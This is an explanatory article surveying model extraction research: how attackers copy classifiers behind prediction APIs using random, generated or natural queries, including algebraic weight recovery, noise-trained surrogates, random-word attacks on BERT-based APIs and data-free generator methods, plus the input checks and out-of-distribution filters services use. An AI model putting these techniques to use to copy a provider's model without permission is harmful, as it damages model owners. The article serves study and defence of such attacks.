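# Why prediction APIs refuse random and synthetic queries from model copiers, and how attackers get queries accepted

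## How a model is copied through its API, and where the queries come from

Model extraction, also called model stealing, means copying a machine-learning model's behaviour using its answers to queries. It requires no break-in, because many companies sell the use of a model without handing over the model itself. A customer sends an input over the internet, and the company's server runs the model on it and returns a prediction. The interface for this exchange is a prediction API (application programming interface). *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from a training API, which customers use to develop their own models. Customers of a prediction API typically pay per query and see neither the model's architecture nor its parameters, the numbers set during training.

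Suppose a company has trained a classifier on photographs of German traffic signs, and one of its customers makes dashboard cameras. The customer sends a small cropped photograph, and the API returns one of 43 labels, such as "stop" or "speed limit 80", perhaps with a probability for each label. Researchers have studied many targets like this. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) found the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a public collection of images of 43 kinds of sign, in 13 of 47 papers on copying image classifiers.

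An attacker can open an account with the same company. The classifier behind the API is called the target model (many papers say "victim"), and the attacker's copy is called the surrogate. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) lists other names for the copy, including "substitute", "knockoff" and "clone".

The word "surrogate" can be confusing because some authors use it for the attacker's inputs as well as for the copied model. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019), for example, uses "surrogate data" for cat pictures that an attacker sends to a classifier of dog breeds. This is probably why people speak loosely of APIs rejecting surrogates. An API can refuse a query, but it never receives the surrogate model, which stays on the attacker's own computer.

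### The four steps

1. **Obtain inputs.** The attacker collects or generates images in the format that the API accepts. They need no labels, since the target model will supply them.
2. **Send them.** Each query uses up part of the query budget, the number of queries that the attacker can afford or that the service permits. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, recorded a minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 predictions at Google, which would put a million queries at $500.
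3. **Store the answers.** The pairs of query and answer form the transfer set. For one photograph the stored answer may be only "speed limit 80". It may also be 0.70 for "speed limit 80", 0.25 for "speed limit 30" and small values for the other 41 labels, which tells the attacker how near the photograph lies to the border between two labels.
4. **Train the surrogate.** This is ordinary supervised learning with the target's answers in place of true labels. If the target returned probabilities $p_k$ and the surrogate currently gives $q_k$, training adjusts the surrogate to reduce $-\sum_k p_k \log q_k$, a quantity that is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match.

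Step four on its own is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Companies legitimately distill their own models into smaller ones, but distilling a competitor's model without permission causes disputes.

The attacker can go through the steps once or in a loop, using the half-trained surrogate to choose the next inputs. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, compare the loop to active learning, in which a learning program picks the examples to be labelled. They stress that the attacker can use any input, including one that would never occur in real data. A human annotator would balk at labelling such inputs, but software labels whatever it receives. The traffic-sign classifier assigns one of its 43 labels even to a photograph of a cat, because it has no output for "none of these".

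### The first attacks

The 2023 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues traces the idea back to 2005, but most of the literature dates from 2016 onwards. In that year Tramèr and colleagues copied models on two commercial services, Amazon's and BigML's. Their simplest attack used algebra. A logistic regression, one of the most common simple classifiers, multiplies each of $d$ input numbers by a weight, adds a constant and converts the sum into a probability. The attacker can undo the conversion, so every returned probability gives a linear equation in the $d$ weights and the constant, and $d+1$ random queries are almost always enough to solve for them. Copying a digit-recognition model on Amazon's service took 650 queries and 70 seconds. Copying a decision tree on BigML took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes. The copies matched the targets on every input the researchers tried. The researchers had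 trained the target models in their own accounts.

That algebra does not carry over to a deep neural network that returns only a label. Papernot, Jha and colleagues studied this case in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016, often dated 2017 after its conference publication). They first tried random noise as queries, but the surrogate failed to learn. They succeeded by starting with a small set of real examples, training a first surrogate on the target's labels for them, and using that surrogate to compute altered versions of the examples as the next queries. Over six rounds, they expanded 100 handwritten digits to 6,400 inputs.

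Papernot and colleagues also ran the method against a traffic-sign classifier that they had trained on GTSRB. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a 2023 survey, counts this as the first attack on that task by someone who sees only the model's outputs. The surrogate read 71.42% of test signs correctly when it started from 1,000 photographs, and 60.12% when it started from 500. Papernot and colleagues used the surrogates, which were too inaccurate to sell as products, to work out small changes to a sign image that make the target misread it. At one strength of alteration, between 64% and 69% of the changed images fooled the target, and the less accurate surrogate worked about as well as the other.

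### Accuracy and agreement

A surrogate can therefore be poor at the task and still useful as a copy. Researchers keep the two qualities apart with two measures over $N$ test inputs. Write $S(x)$ for the surrogate's answer to input $x$, $T(x)$ for the target's, and $y$ for the true label. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[S(x_i)=y_i], \qquad \text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[S(x_i)=T(x_i)],$$

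where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 if not. Many papers call agreement "fidelity".

Suppose a target model reads 90 of 100 photographs of signs correctly and mistakes ten "80" signs for "30" signs. One surrogate repeats all ten mistakes and adds four of its own, so its accuracy is 86% and its agreement with the target is 96%. A second surrogate reads eight of those ten signs correctly, repeats the target's mistake on the other two, and misreads four signs that the target reads correctly. Its accuracy is 94%, higher than the target's 90%, but its agreement is only 88%. The accuracies of a surrogate and its target can't differ by more than the share of inputs on which they disagree, because one can be right and the other wrong only where their answers differ.

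Whether accuracy or agreement matters more depends on the attacker's goal. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) connect accuracy with theft, where the attacker wants a working sign reader without paying for one, and agreement with reconnaissance, where the attacker studies the copy in order to attack the original. They also found that copying a model by training limits how closely the copy can agree with it. In a test on a small benchmark of clothing images, they gave the attacker the target's exact training set. Because training involves random choices, the surrogates still agreed with the target on only about 93.4% of ordinary test images. On images of uniformly random pixels, agreement fell to 60.2%. An agreement figure therefore means little without knowing which inputs were tested, since a surrogate can match its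 target closely on the pictures customers send but much less closely on other inputs.

### In-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs

An input is in-distribution if it resembles the company's training data and the inputs the target model normally receives, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. For the traffic-sign service, a blurred photograph of a German stop sign in the rain is in-distribution. A photograph of a cat, a scanned page of text and a square of random pixels are OOD.

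Whether an input is in-distribution depends on the model. A photo of a cat is in-distribution for a pet classifier but not for a classifier of German traffic signs. It is also a matter of degree. A Belgian stop sign has the same shape and colours as a German one, and may well resemble the training photos more than a German sign half covered in snow does, even though the snowy photo comes from an honest customer.

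### Where the queries come from

Query sources differ in how much the attacker needs to start with, from knowledge of the input format alone to the same kind of data the company holds.

| Source of queries | What the attacker needs | Example for the traffic-sign service | Position relative to normal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | The input format | A grid of random colours | OOD |
| Generated inputs | A program that makes images, sometimes a few real ones to start from | Patterns that a network adjusts after each batch of answers | Usually OOD, depending on the generator |
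| Unrelated natural data | Any public image collection | Cats, furniture, landscapes | OOD |
| Related natural data | Knowledge of the task | Road signs from other countries | Borderline |
| Data like the target's own training set | Access to the same kind of source | Photographs of German signs | In-distribution |

"Natural" here means collected from the world rather than generated. The 2025 review by Oliynyk and colleagues sorts attacks in nearly the same way, and puts noise and generated inputs together in a "data-free" class. Strictly, in data-free extraction the attacker has no real data and generates every query. The review uses the term more loosely and includes attacks whose image generator learned from real photographs, because the surrogate itself never trains on real photographs. Some attacks also belong on two rungs. Papernot and colleagues, for example, generated queries from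 real examples.

The number of queries an attacker needs depends heavily on where they come from. Oliynyk and colleagues found that attacks on artificial data usually need millions, while most experiments overall used fewer than 50,000. Jagielski and colleagues gave an attacker the unlabelled images used to train a house-number classifier. With labels for only 250 of them, and a training method that also learns from the unlabelled rest, the surrogate reached 95.82% accuracy against the target's 97.36%. On the same task, *DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) obtained 52.1% agreement with the target from 2,000 generated queries, and presented this as a clear advance over earlier generators. The two set-ups also differ in other ways, such as the second attacker seeing only labels, but the gap is too wide for those differences to explain all of it.

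The usual explanation for random and synthetic queries is that attackers have no choice. *PRADA* (2018), an early paper on detecting extraction, assumes an attacker who lacks a large set of natural samples and must make synthetic ones. Thesia and Suthar point to medical and industrial imaging, where public pictures of the right kind may not exist. Jagielski and colleagues argue instead that a thief who wants a model for local use presumably has inputs to run it on, and can use those as queries. Their argument is much stronger for traffic signs, which anyone with a camera and a car can photograph, than for rare-disease scans. Oliynyk and colleagues suspect that related natural data is the most realistic case for image classifiers, and note that researchers have studied it least.

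### What a live service can do about a query

Researchers usually attack a target that answers every query. A live service can instead refuse a query and return an error, or close the account. It can also mislead the sender, as in the defence of Kariyappa and Qureshi, which returns deliberately wrong predictions for inputs that look OOD and correct ones for the rest. A refusal leaves the transfer set one example short, and a closed account stops the second step. A false answer may do more harm than a refusal, because the attacker pays for it, stores it and trains on it, possibly without noticing.

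All three responses depend on telling an attacker's queries from a customer's, which is easier when the queries come from the lower rungs. Attackers who lack data generally send out-of-distribution (OOD) queries. Kariyappa and Qureshi wrote in 2019 that every existing attack did so, which was too broad a claim given the experiments of Jagielski and colleagues a few months earlier. Generated images tend to carry traces of the program that made them, and *Model-Guardian* (2025) proposes a detector for those traces. A generator that starts untrained is even easier to spot, because its first queries are close to pure noise. Thesia and Suthar observe that thousands of these queries in a row teach the surrogate little and give any monitoring system an obvious signal.

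*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) reports a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry. When asked how many queries outsiders could send to their systems, 36.5% said none. About 16% allowed fewer than 100 queries, and about as many set no limit. Only 12% gave a figure between 100 and 100,000, the range used in 25 of the 40 attack papers in the comparison, and 19% did not reply. Many published attacks thus assume a query limit that few real systems have, since most allow either far fewer queries or an unlimited number. The question covered only the number of queries, so the answers do not show how many systems would reject queries because of their content.

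## What random and generated inputs teach a surrogate

Random inputs are easy to generate in unlimited numbers and require no knowledge of the task. They can also be informative, because a target model applies the same weights to meaningless inputs as to meaningful ones, so every unaltered output reveals something about those weights. With the simplest models, a few random queries reveal all the weights. With larger models, a surrogate may learn how the target responds to noise but much less about how it responds to the inputs customers send. In all the experiments in this section, researchers set up the target models themselves, and the targets answered every query.

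### Solving for the weights

Each query to a logistic regression, as described earlier, gives the attacker one linear equation:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + \beta,$$

where $p$ is the returned probability, $x_1,\dots,x_d$ are the inputs that the attacker chose, and the weights $w_1,\dots,w_d$ and the constant $\beta$ are unknown.

Suppose a lender's model takes two features, income and debt, both on a scale from −1 to 1, and returns the probability that an applicant will repay. An attacker sends three random points:

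| Query (income, debt) | Returned $p$ | Resulting equation |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.2) | 0.802 | $0.5w_1 + 0.2w_2 + \beta = 1.4$ |
| (−0.4, 0.6) | 0.168 | $-0.4w_1 + 0.6w_2 + \beta = -1.6$ |
| (0.1, −0.7) | 0.964 | $0.1w_1 - 0.7w_2 + \beta = 3.3$ |

The only solution is $w_1 = 2$, $w_2 = -3$ and $\beta = 1$, which is the lender's entire model. Any three points not on a straight line would have worked, and three random points almost never fall on one.

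Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to copy models of this kind, and 113 at most, which would have cost less than $0.10 at Google's prices. The copies' probabilities differed from the targets' by less than one part in a billion. No query depends on an earlier answer, so the attacker can send them all in one batch. The number of queries doesn't grow with the size of the company's training set.

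With more than two classes, the equations are no longer linear, but the attacker can still fit the unknowns numerically with roughly one query per unknown. Tramèr and colleagues extended this to a small neural network trained on census records, which had 2,225 unknowns. After 1,112 random queries, the surrogate's predictions matched the target's on 98.2% of real records and 94.3% of random inputs. After 11,125 queries, they matched on more than 99.9% of both.

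These attacks use the returned probabilities. When the service returned only labels, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries for multiclass regressions and neural networks. Choosing the inputs well reduces that number. For example, a model with one feature might change its answer from "no" to "yes" at an unknown threshold. An attacker who always queries the midpoint of the interval that must contain the threshold halves that interval each time, so ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. Random points would take on the order of a thousand queries to do the same. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used more general versions of this search to copy most linear classifiers from labels alone, for about $0.09 in Amazon queries. When the service randomly returned wrong labels at a fixed rate, the cost rose to $3.65.

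Extending the algebra to deep networks is much harder. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero when their weighted input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. As long as no unit switches between these states, the network's raw scores are a linear function of the input, so an attacker who locates the switching points can solve for the weights piece by piece. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), such attacks still require very precise arithmetic, typically 64-bit, and work only on relatively small or simple networks. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) reports that in networks trained on handwritten digits and on clothing images, some units stay on for practically every random input. Switching them off can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the network's depth. The paper offers an algorithm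 that works around such units, but random queries alone reveal little about them.

### Noise images

An attacker can train a surrogate on the target's answers to noise without trying to recover the target's exact weights. In *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs*, Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer (2019) used four collections of small greyscale images, each with ten classes, and trained a small convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the image) as the target on each. They then made 600,000 black-and-white images by choosing each pixel at random, with the chance of white ranging from 1% to 91%. They trained the surrogate only on these images and the target's full probabilities for them. They assumed the attacker knew the target's architecture, so the surrogate used the same one, apart from some layers that discourage overfitting.

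| Collection | Target accuracy | Surrogate accuracy | Answers naming the rarest class, out of 600,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.0% | 95.9% | 198 |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 94.8% | 81.2% | 272 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 92.2% | 75.3% | 12 |
| Letters A to J (notMNIST) | 88.6% | 10.5% | 3,950 |

The first surrogate classified 96% of digits correctly, although it was trained without any images of digits. When a real network is given noise, its ten output probabilities vary from one image to the next instead of all being equal, and this variation reflects how the network's filters respond.

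The main weakness of noise is class imbalance, as the last column of the table shows. Noise images differ from one another far less than shirts differ from shoes, so the target assigns most of them to a few classes. It labeled only 12 of the 600,000 images "sneaker". Roberts and colleagues compensated by giving rare answers more weight in training, but they still had only 12 sneaker examples, and the surrogate called most shoes sandals. An attacker who received only labels would probably do even worse, because full probabilities include a value for "sneaker" in every answer, even when another class has the highest probability.

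An even spread of answers doesn't guarantee a good surrogate either. The letters produced the most even spread but by far the worst surrogate, which answered "e" to almost everything and scored about as well as guessing. Roberts and colleagues propose using the ratio between the surrogate's and the target's accuracy to measure how complex a dataset is. That seems doubtful for the letters, since the target scored only a few points lower on them than on clothing.

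A surrogate's accuracy depends heavily on the kind of noise it is trained on. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, with 60,000 images and a shorter training run, the surrogate reached 76.6% accuracy when fair coin tosses set the pixels, but 11.7% when the pixels were random shades of grey, all equally likely. The best result by far, 98.0%, came from the Ising model, a physics model of magnets in which neighbouring points tend to take the same value, so its images consist of blotches instead of fine speckle. This surrogate was more accurate than the one trained on 600,000 images of independent pixels, and it needed a tenth of the queries.

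Roberts and colleagues attribute the improvement to the correlation between neighbouring pixels. The target's filters look at patches of three by three pixels. Under fair coin tosses, only one such patch in 512 is entirely white, whereas the inside of a thick pen stroke consists almost entirely of them. Blotchy noise therefore activates the filters in a way that is closer to how digits do. The Ising images were also more varied than the coin tosses, because they mixed ten strengths of correlation, and this variety may have contributed to the improvement. But when the researchers tried each strength separately, a moderate one worked best for digits, Japanese characters and clothing, which supports their explanation. The letters needed a much stronger one.

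Some recent experiments with noise may be less alarming for model owners than they look. In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026), a "teacher" network trained on digits has three extra outputs that stand for nothing. A "student" network trains on pure noise to match only those three outputs, and afterwards it can classify digits. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) studies the same effect with 60,000 noise images. The first paper attributes the student's success to teacher and student starting from identical random weights, which an outside attacker would not normally have. The closest realistic case is a company and an attacker both building on the same public model, which is common for text models.

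### Random words

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) tested that case in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*. BERT is a language model that Google trained on a large amount of text and released publicly. Developers adapt it to particular tasks with a modest amount of further training. Krishna and colleagues made their target models by adapting BERT to four tasks, and the attacker's surrogates also started from BERT.

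The tasks were judging whether a sentence is positive or negative (SST2), deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (MNLI), finding a question's answer in a paragraph (SQuAD), and answering yes-or-no questions about a paragraph (BoolQ). One set of queries was made of random words from Wikipedia's vocabulary, and the other used real Wikipedia sentences and paragraphs. The target sentiment model labeled a random string that began "cent 1977, preparation" as negative with 76.5% confidence.

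The random queries had some structure. For MNLI, the second sentence repeated the first with three words replaced. For SQuAD, the researchers built each question from words in the paragraph, put a word such as "what" in front and added a question mark. They built questions for the Wikipedia paragraphs the same way, so even those paragraphs came with nonsensical questions.

| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Target | Surrogate, random words | Surrogate, Wikipedia text |
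|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| MNLI | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| SQuAD | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 F1 | 79.1 F1 | 86.1 F1 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | Training failed | 66.8% |

F1 measures, from 0 to 100, how much the words of the predicted answer overlap with the correct one. On BoolQ, the surrogate learned nothing usable from random words. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a yes or no carries too little information for such a complex task, or that the target was too inaccurate to copy, since always giving the more common answer would already score 62.1%. Fifty times as many Wikipedia queries, which cost about $516, raised the surrogate's accuracy to 72.7%.

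Real text helped most when queries were scarce. With a tenth of the SST2 queries, random words gave 75.9% accuracy and Wikipedia text gave 89.6%. On SQuAD, random words reached 60.6 F1 with a tenth of the table's query budget and 85.8 with ten times the table's budget. Wikipedia text had scored close to 85.8 with the table's budget. An attacker can make up for poor queries by sending more of them, as long as the service keeps answering.

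Krishna and colleagues also investigated why random queries are less useful. They trained the SQuAD target five times on the same data, changing only the random seed. The five models performed equally well, and their answers to real questions agreed at 90.4 F1. Agreement fell to 53.0 on Wikipedia queries and 41.2 on random queries. Jagielski and colleagues' clothing classifiers showed the same pattern on random pixels. A model's answers to nonsense depend heavily on chance effects in its training, and a surrogate that learns to reproduce those effects gains nothing on real questions.

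Some nonsensical queries train a surrogate better than others. Surrogates trained on queries that all five models answered the same way did much better than surrogates trained on the same number of random queries. These queries still made little sense to people. Three volunteers gave the models' exact answer to 22% of the random ones, compared with 77% of real questions.

Much of the surrogate's ability came from BERT's pretraining, which had already given it a good representation of English, so it only had to learn the task from the random queries. When the researchers replaced BERT with a question-answering network that had no such pretraining, training on the target's answers to random queries gave at most 55.9 F1, compared with 79.5 for training on its answers to real questions. Using the same pretrained model as the target mattered less. A surrogate built on XLNet, a stronger public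 language model, scored 80.9 F1 after training on the BERT target's answers to random queries, while a BERT surrogate scored 79.1.

### Data-free extraction

Random queries are less useful for copying image models when the attacker starts without a pretrained model. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) included pure noise as a control. Noise produced a surrogate with 84.1% accuracy when the target read house numbers (SVHN), but only 10.0%, which is chance, when the target classified images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. The harder task requires more informative inputs, which Truong and colleagues train a second network to produce.

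That network is the generator, $G$. It converts a list of random numbers $z$ into an image $x = G(z)$. The surrogate $S$ starts untrained, as does the generator, and the attack alternates between them:

1. The generator produces a batch of images, and both target and surrogate classify them.
2. The attacker measures how far the two sets of answers differ, and adjusts the generator to make the difference larger.
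3. The generator, now fixed, produces new batches. The target classifies these too, and the attacker adjusts the surrogate to make the difference smaller.
4. The cycle repeats until the query budget runs out.

The generator thus keeps moving towards images that the surrogate still gets wrong, and the surrogate keeps correcting its mistakes. In symbols,

$$\min_S \max_G \; \mathbb{E}_z\big[L(G(z))\big], \qquad L(x) = \sum_{k} |t_k(x) - s_k(x)|,$$

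where $t_k$ and $s_k$ are the raw scores that target and surrogate give to class $k$ before converting them into probabilities. The API returns only probabilities, but the attacker can take their logarithms and subtract the average, which recovers the target's raw scores almost exactly. Comparing probabilities with a more common measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, cut the surrogate's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to 76.7%. That measure gives the generator less and less guidance as the surrogate approaches the target.

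Step 2 is where the attack spends extra queries. To improve an image, the attacker has to know how $L$ changes when the pixels change. For the surrogate that is a routine calculation, but it would require the target's weights for the target. The attacker therefore estimates the change by experiment. After querying $x$, the attacker nudges the image by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ in a random direction $u$ and queries it again. With $m$ such directions and $d$ pixel values, the estimate is

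$$\nabla_x L \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\,\frac{L(x+\epsilon u_i)-L(x)}{\epsilon}\,u_i .$$

The generator belongs to the attacker, who can then calculate how to change its weights so that it produces better pixels.

More directions make the estimate more accurate but leave fewer queries for the surrogate. Truong and colleagues trained the surrogate on five batches for each batch used to train the generator. With one direction per image, 5 of every 7 queries (71%) trained the surrogate, and with ten directions only 5 of every 16 (31%) did. The attack reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after about 10 million queries with one direction, compared with 20 million with ten. A single random direction is a very poor estimate of the best one, but the sign of the measured change shows which way along it increases the disagreement. When the researchers flipped that sign at random, accuracy never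 rose above 20%.

On house numbers, the surrogate reached 95.2% accuracy with 2 million queries, one percentage point below the target. On CIFAR-10, it reached 88.1% with 20 million queries, compared with 95.5% for the target. At the Google price that Tramèr and colleagues recorded, those queries would cost $1,000 and $10,000. These counts exclude the queries an attacker would need to find good training settings, and Truong and colleagues report signs that the results are sensitive to those settings.

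An untrained generator has random weights, so its first queries are close to noise. Thesia and Suthar call this the cold start and argue that it perpetuates itself. A classifier assigns a class to any input, so their claim that the target's decision boundaries are "undefined" for noise is too strong. But if the target's answers barely change when the attacker slightly alters a noise image, the estimated gradient is close to zero, and the generator gets almost no guidance on how to produce anything else. Thesia and Suthar avoid the problem by starting with a pretrained image generator.

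### Class balance and stability

Estimating gradients by slightly changing an image works badly when the API returns only a label, because a small change rarely alters the label. DisGUIDE, a 2023 method, trains two surrogates and adjusts the generator to make them disagree. If two surrogates give different answers, at least one must differ from the target. The attacker owns both surrogates, so training the generator requires no queries.

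A generator that only seeks disagreement may keep producing images of one class, which would bring back the imbalance that Roberts and colleagues saw with noise. Newer methods therefore add a second objective. They average the surrogates' predicted probabilities over a batch, and adjust the generator so that the average is spread evenly over the classes. Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *CaBaGE*, went further and balanced the classes at three points:

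- Eight generators share each batch, so that if one neglects a class, another can make up for it.
- The attacker generates 1,000 candidate images, and sends the target only 250, chosen to cover the predicted classes evenly and to divide the surrogates as much as possible.
- The attacker stores answered queries by class, keeps the difficult ones longest, and trains the surrogates on equal numbers from each class. Reusing a stored answer costs nothing, and the surrogates train on 12 stored batches for every new one.

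The attacker in these experiments received only labels and did not know how many classes there were, so the surrogate gained a new output whenever the target returned a new label. With 25,000 queries, one surrogate for handwritten digits reached 94.5% accuracy, compared with 99.3% for its target. With 250,000 queries to a CIFAR-10 target that scored 93.9%, the surrogate reached only 26.0%. Reaching 89.3% on CIFAR-10 took 8 million queries. Better balance makes each query more useful, but copying a classifier of ordinary photographs this way still takes millions of queries.

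The selection step that gives "selective query" its name did not consistently improve accuracy. Rosenthal and colleagues added their three components one at a time in 13 settings, and adding selection, the last of the three, raised average accuracy in seven settings and lowered it in six.

*Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) addresses another problem, which is that every change to the generator also changes the images the surrogate trains on, and the surrogate can lose some of what it learned from earlier ones. In one run of DisGUIDE on CIFAR-10, a surrogate had 51.4% accuracy after 7.4 million queries and 74.1% after 8.8 million. An attacker without any real data has no test set to measure this accuracy, so they can't tell which is the better point to stop.

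Their remedy is to keep a slowly changing base version of the generator. In each round, a copy of the base is trained for two quick steps to suit the current surrogates, then generates that round's queries. The base is then moved part of the way towards the copy. The base therefore accumulates changes that are useful in every round and mostly loses those that suit only one, so the images change less between rounds. With 10 million label-only queries on CIFAR-10, the final surrogate scored 85.2%, against 81.8% for DisGUIDE. The gap was larger in the second quarter of the query budget, when average accuracy was 76.4% with the new method and 61.2% with DisGUIDE, so an attacker who had to stop early would lose much less accuracy with the new method.

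Accuracy figures from different papers on data-free extraction are hard to compare. When Nguyen and colleagues re-ran the method of Truong and colleagues on CIFAR-10, they obtained 59.1% accuracy with 30 million queries, far below the published 88.1% with 20 million. In tests by Rosenthal and colleagues, DisGUIDE's copy of a digit classifier reached 91.2% accuracy with 25,000 queries, but in tests by Nguyen and colleagues, its copy reached only 80.0% with 1.2 million. The tests used different networks and pixel scales. According to Nguyen and colleagues, DisGUIDE's original experiments had put the target's training images on the same scale as the generator's output, which an attacker could rarely arrange. This problem mainly affects attacks on services that take raw numbers, since the range of values in an ordinary picture file is public.

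Reported query counts can also be too low. Rosenthal and colleagues found that the published code for another method, IDEAL, sent the target many altered versions of each image but counted them all as one query. On CIFAR images, the real number of queries was 162 times the reported number.

Most of this work uses small images in evenly sized classes, and Rosenthal and colleagues caution that the results may not hold for other data. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that data-free extraction now extends beyond images, and *FlowGuard* (2026) examines it as a threat to systems that detect intrusions into energy networks.

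Training the generator does not make its output realistic, because neither objective rewards images that look like photographs. Truong and colleagues printed four images from near the end of an attack on the CIFAR-10 target and saw no resemblance to the pictures in the target's training set.

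## How a service tests and answers a single query

A service can examine each query before the target model answers it. Most services already run some checks, usually to spare customers useless answers. Researchers have proposed adding statistical tests that check whether an input resembles the model's training data. These tests work very well for some tasks and barely at all for others. When attacks are rare, most of the queries flagged by even a good test come from honest customers.

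### Ordinary input checks

The simplest checks concern the file itself. Pl@ntNet, a service that names plants from photographs, accepts only JPEG and PNG images, with at most five images and 50 MB in total per request, according to its documentation page *Single-species identification*. Such limits don't hinder an attacker much, because a grid of random colours can be saved as a valid JPEG. Range checks on numbers have the same weakness. The lender in the earlier example could refuse impossible incomes, but the equation-solving attack works with random points inside the permitted range.

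Services that process an input in several stages can reject more queries. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a face search that first looks for the largest face in an image and then compares it with a stored collection. If the first stage finds no face, the service returns an error, according to AWS's *SearchFacesByImage*, and skips the comparison. Most noise images would presumably fail here. Very small faces may fail too, since AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* give 32 pixels on the shorter side as the minimum size the system learned to recognise. Customers can also turn on a quality filter, which is off by default, to discard blurred faces, faces in extreme poses and objects that the detector mistook for faces.

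Speech services do something similar. Microsoft documents separate "no match" codes for audio that starts with only silence and audio that starts with only noise. The check is imperfect, and Microsoft's *Known issues* lists a Dutch speech model that sometimes turns pure background noise into words.

Pl@ntNet comes closest to a true out-of-distribution filter. If its model classifies a picture as most probably a landscape, a person or an object, the API returns the error "404 Species not found" instead of a plant name. But customers can turn this off with the "no-reject" setting and receive the less probable plant names instead. Pl@ntNet's *Advice for researchers and other non-profit partners* strongly encourages them to do so, especially if insects or scientific equipment may appear in their pictures. The filter might refuse a legitimate query, such as a botanist's photograph of a bee on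 a flower.

None of these documents gives model copying as a reason for the checks. Microsoft's security guidance, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), recommends validating every query and rejecting any that does not meet "the model's definition of input correctness". This advice addresses a different threat, the recovery of private training data, but the same check would also hinder a model copier. The guidance describes its measures as already in use at Microsoft but does not name the services or the tests.

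Very little is publicly known about whether live services use OOD filters against copying. Providers that do have good reason to keep quiet, since the details would help attackers. All the detection rates below come from lab experiments in which researchers chose both the attack queries and the "ordinary" ones.

### Four ways to score an input

Most filters compute a number for each input and compare it with a threshold. The service sets the threshold using ordinary queries, for example so that 95% of them pass.

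Two common scores use only the target model's output. The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score $z_k$ for each class $k$, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The maximum softmax probability is simply the largest $p_k$, the model's confidence in its top answer. A filter flags the input if this confidence is too low. The energy score keeps the overall size of the raw scores, which softmax throws away:

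$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

Familiar inputs tend to produce at least one large raw score, which makes their energy very negative, so the filter flags inputs whose energy is too high.

The other two scores use features, the numbers that a network computes in the layer before its last. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the input's features $f(x)$ lie from those of the nearest class:

$$D(x) = \min_c\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma_c^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c).$$

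Here $\mu_c$ is the average of the features over the training images of class $c$, and $\Sigma_c$ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. A given deviation counts less in a direction where the class varies a lot. If the features are uncorrelated, the formula divides each squared difference by that feature's variance and adds up the results.

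Finally, the service can train a second classifier to separate its own training data from a collection of unrelated inputs. In the simplest version, logistic regression, the estimated probability that an input is OOD is

$$P(\text{OOD}\mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot f(x)+b)}},$$

with weights $w$ and a constant $b$ set during training. Of the four scores, only this one requires examples of OOD inputs.

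Suppose a sign classifier has three classes and two features. All three inputs below are nearest to the same class, whose features average (6, 2), have variances 1 and 0.25, and are uncorrelated. The second classifier has learned $w = (-1, -2)$ and $b = 8$.

| Input | Raw scores | Features | Max. softmax | Energy | Distance | P(OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 9, 4, 2 | (7, 2.5) | 0.992 | −9.01 | 2 | 0.02 |
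| Cat | 2, 1, 0 | (5, 0.5) | 0.665 | −2.41 | 10 | 0.88 |
| Noise | 3, −2, −4 | (3, 0) | 0.992 | −3.01 | 25 | 0.99 |

For the cat, the distance is $(5-6)^2/1 + (0.5-2)^2/0.25 = 1 + 9 = 10$. A filter that requires 90% confidence flags the cat but accepts the noise. A filter that instead uses energy with a threshold of −6, distance with a threshold of 8, or the second classifier with a threshold of 0.5 flags both the cat and the noise and accepts the stop sign.

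### Why a network can be confident about noise

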